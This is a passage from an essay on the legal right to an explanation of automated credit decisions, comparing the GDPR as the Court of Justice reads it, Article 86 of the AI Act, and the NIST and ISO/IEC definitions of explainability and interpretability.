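Suppose first that the bank's network refused the applicant automatically, so the GDPR applies. The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual like the one in the bank's letter might be enough. But it also held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and the letter doesn't mention the applicant's long spell in one job. A safer letter would add that the bank also considered her time in that job, which raised her score compared with the average applicant's.

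A feature attribution would show her which data counted, but it would probably help her less, because it wouldn't necessarily show what score a different form would have received. The surrogate rule is riskier still, because it gave the newly self-employed man the wrong reason. A letter with that reason would have been clear and concise but would still have broken the law, because it wouldn't have described the procedure the bank actually applied to him.

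Suppose a loan officer refused the applicant after seeing her score of 0.38, and that Article 86 applies to the bank. The bank would have to tell her what the network contributed to the decision. For example, it might write that the network recommends refusal for any score below 0.5, and that the officer could have overruled it but did not. The bank would also have to give the main elements of the decision. It could claim that the low score was the main element and give no further explanation. The applicant could reply that an unexplained number is hardly a meaningful explanation. She would have a good argument, but the article doesn't settle the matter.

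If a branch manager's note had influenced the bank's language model, an answer that left out the note would omit a main element, even if the bank gave that answer in good faith.

Austria's social affairs ministry has tried to make Article 86 easier to apply. It commissioned the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center, 2025) to advise companies on answering requests under the article, and published a 60-page legal opinion on it, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article, finds weaknesses in Article 86's enforceability and accountability. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR clearly obliges the bank to justify counting missed payments.

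### "How" and "why" in the standards

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they can acquire legal force. A company that meets a standard the EU has recognised for the AI Act is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If such a standard defined "interpret", the definition could in practice determine what a bank has to tell its loan officers.

NIST, the US standards agency, published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. The first, *explanation*, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, but doesn't require these to be correct or intelligible. The second, *meaningful*, requires that the intended audience be able to understand them. The third, *explanation accuracy*, requires them to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. A system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong answer. Under the fourth, *knowledge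 limits*, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough. For example, a program that identifies bird species should not name a species when given a photo of an apple, or perhaps a very blurry photo of a bird.

NIST separates its second principle, that explanations be meaningful, from its third, that they be accurate, which lets people identify which one a bad explanation fails to meet. A printout of every weight in the bank's network would be accurate but not meaningful, and the letter to the self-employed man would have the opposite problem. The fourth principle, on knowledge limits, would have helped him more than either if the bank had known that its rule was unreliable for people like him.

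NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risks distinguishes explainability, which concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, from interpretability, which concerns what the output means given the system's purpose. NIST adds that explainability can show how a system made a decision, and interpretability can show why.

The international standards organizations ISO and IEC use the two words in almost the opposite way from NIST. Their 2022 standard on AI terminology defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. According to a note in the standard, this is meant to answer the question "Why?" without claiming that the result was the best one. Their 2020 report on testing AI systems uses "interpretability" for the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. An applicant who asks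 a bank why it refused her is therefore asking about interpretability in NIST's framework and about explainability in the ISO/IEC standard.

In 2025, ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a document devoted to explainable AI. It describes methods of explanation and the purposes of different groups, from developers to end users, and gives guidance on matching methods to purposes. ISO issues a technical specification (TS) when a field is still developing or when agreement on a full standard isn't yet possible, which seems to describe this field after almost a decade of argument about definitions.

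### What "understandable" would add

A legislator might try to avoid these problems by giving people a right to *understandable* decisions, but this would change the GDPR less than one might expect. Article 12 already requires companies to communicate intelligibly and in plain language. The Court of Justice's press release summarising its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

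The word "understandable" could add something if the law required companies to test whether people understand. At present a bank can ask its lawyers whether a letter is clear. Under a stricter duty, it might have to show draft letters to 100 customers and ask each of them which data had counted and what would have changed the result. The experiments with users support this kind of testing, because people's ratings of their own understanding often had little to do with their test scores. Lawmakers would still have to specify whose understanding matters. If 80 of the 100 customers answer correctly, the letter works for a typical applicant, but the other 20 haven't understood why the bank refused them.

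The bigger risk is that the law would lose its requirement of accuracy. In CK's case, an agency told her that it gave some facts about her equal weight and that she had very good credit. Both statements are easy to understand, so if companies only had to give people an understandable account, the agency could argue that it had done so. But what it told her would still not help her contest the refusal, because it apparently described a different result.

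Páez could correctly reply that, on his account of understanding, CK didn't understand her score, since she would have drawn false inferences from what the agency told her. But "understandable" in a statute would more naturally describe the letter than the reader's grasp of the system, and a letter can be understandable and wrong. The texts differ in how clearly they rule this out.

| Text | Must the reader be able to follow it? | Must it be true of the system? |
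|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Yes | Yes, since it must describe what the company "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, if the reader is a deployer | The instructions must be correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, it must be "clear and meaningful" | Not expressly |
| NIST's four principles | Yes | Yes, under a separate principle |
| ISO/IEC definition of explainability | Yes | By implication, since the factors must have influenced the result |

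A court would probably interpret Article 86 as requiring an accurate explanation, because a person can't exercise her rights on the basis of a false one. That interpretation would be harder to reach if the article required only an understandable account, since the word "explanation" suggests that there are facts the account should get right.

### Requiring better models, or better tests

Rudin would rather have the law regulate which models are used than how their decisions are explained. In 2018 she complained that the EU's right to an explanation didn't require an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The judgment in CK's case has since partly resolved the second complaint. Rudin suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker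 version would let companies use black boxes but require them to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

The stronger rule would make accurate explanations much easier to give, since a bank could read them directly from its model. But somebody would have to decide what "equally well" means. The list of rules for predicting strokes did slightly worse than the random forest. A hospital that wanted to use the forest would say this difference justifies its choice, while a patient's lawyer would say the difference is small enough to accept for a model that doctors can follow. It is also hard to prove that no interpretable model is good enough, because the company may not have looked very hard for one. The weaker rule avoids part of this problem by requiring the company to publish the comparison and letting regulators or customers judge it.

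Under either version, the bank would still have to write to the applicant. A table of 60 factors and their points might count as an interpretable model, but the Court of Justice's objection to complex formulas could well apply if the bank sent her only the table.

Babic and colleagues, the critics whom Fleisher answered, argued in 2021 that regulators should concentrate on whether medical AI is safe and effective, and put more of it through clinical trials, instead of insisting on explanations. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work. A trial would also catch a system that looks accurate but harms patients, whereas a plausible explanation might reassure people that the system is safe.

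The argument is harder to extend to lending. An agency whose scores are right about 95% of people can still be wrong about CK, and its overall accuracy doesn't help her challenge her score. If she learns which data counted against her, she can point out that an address is out of date or that a debt belongs to somebody else. A trial suits a patient better than a borrower because the patient and the hospital both want the right diagnosis, while a borrower who disagrees with the bank's assessment needs reasons she can dispute. The law can combine the two approaches, as the AI Act does by requiring high-risk systems to be both appropriately accurate and transparent, though both requirements are in the postponed chapter.
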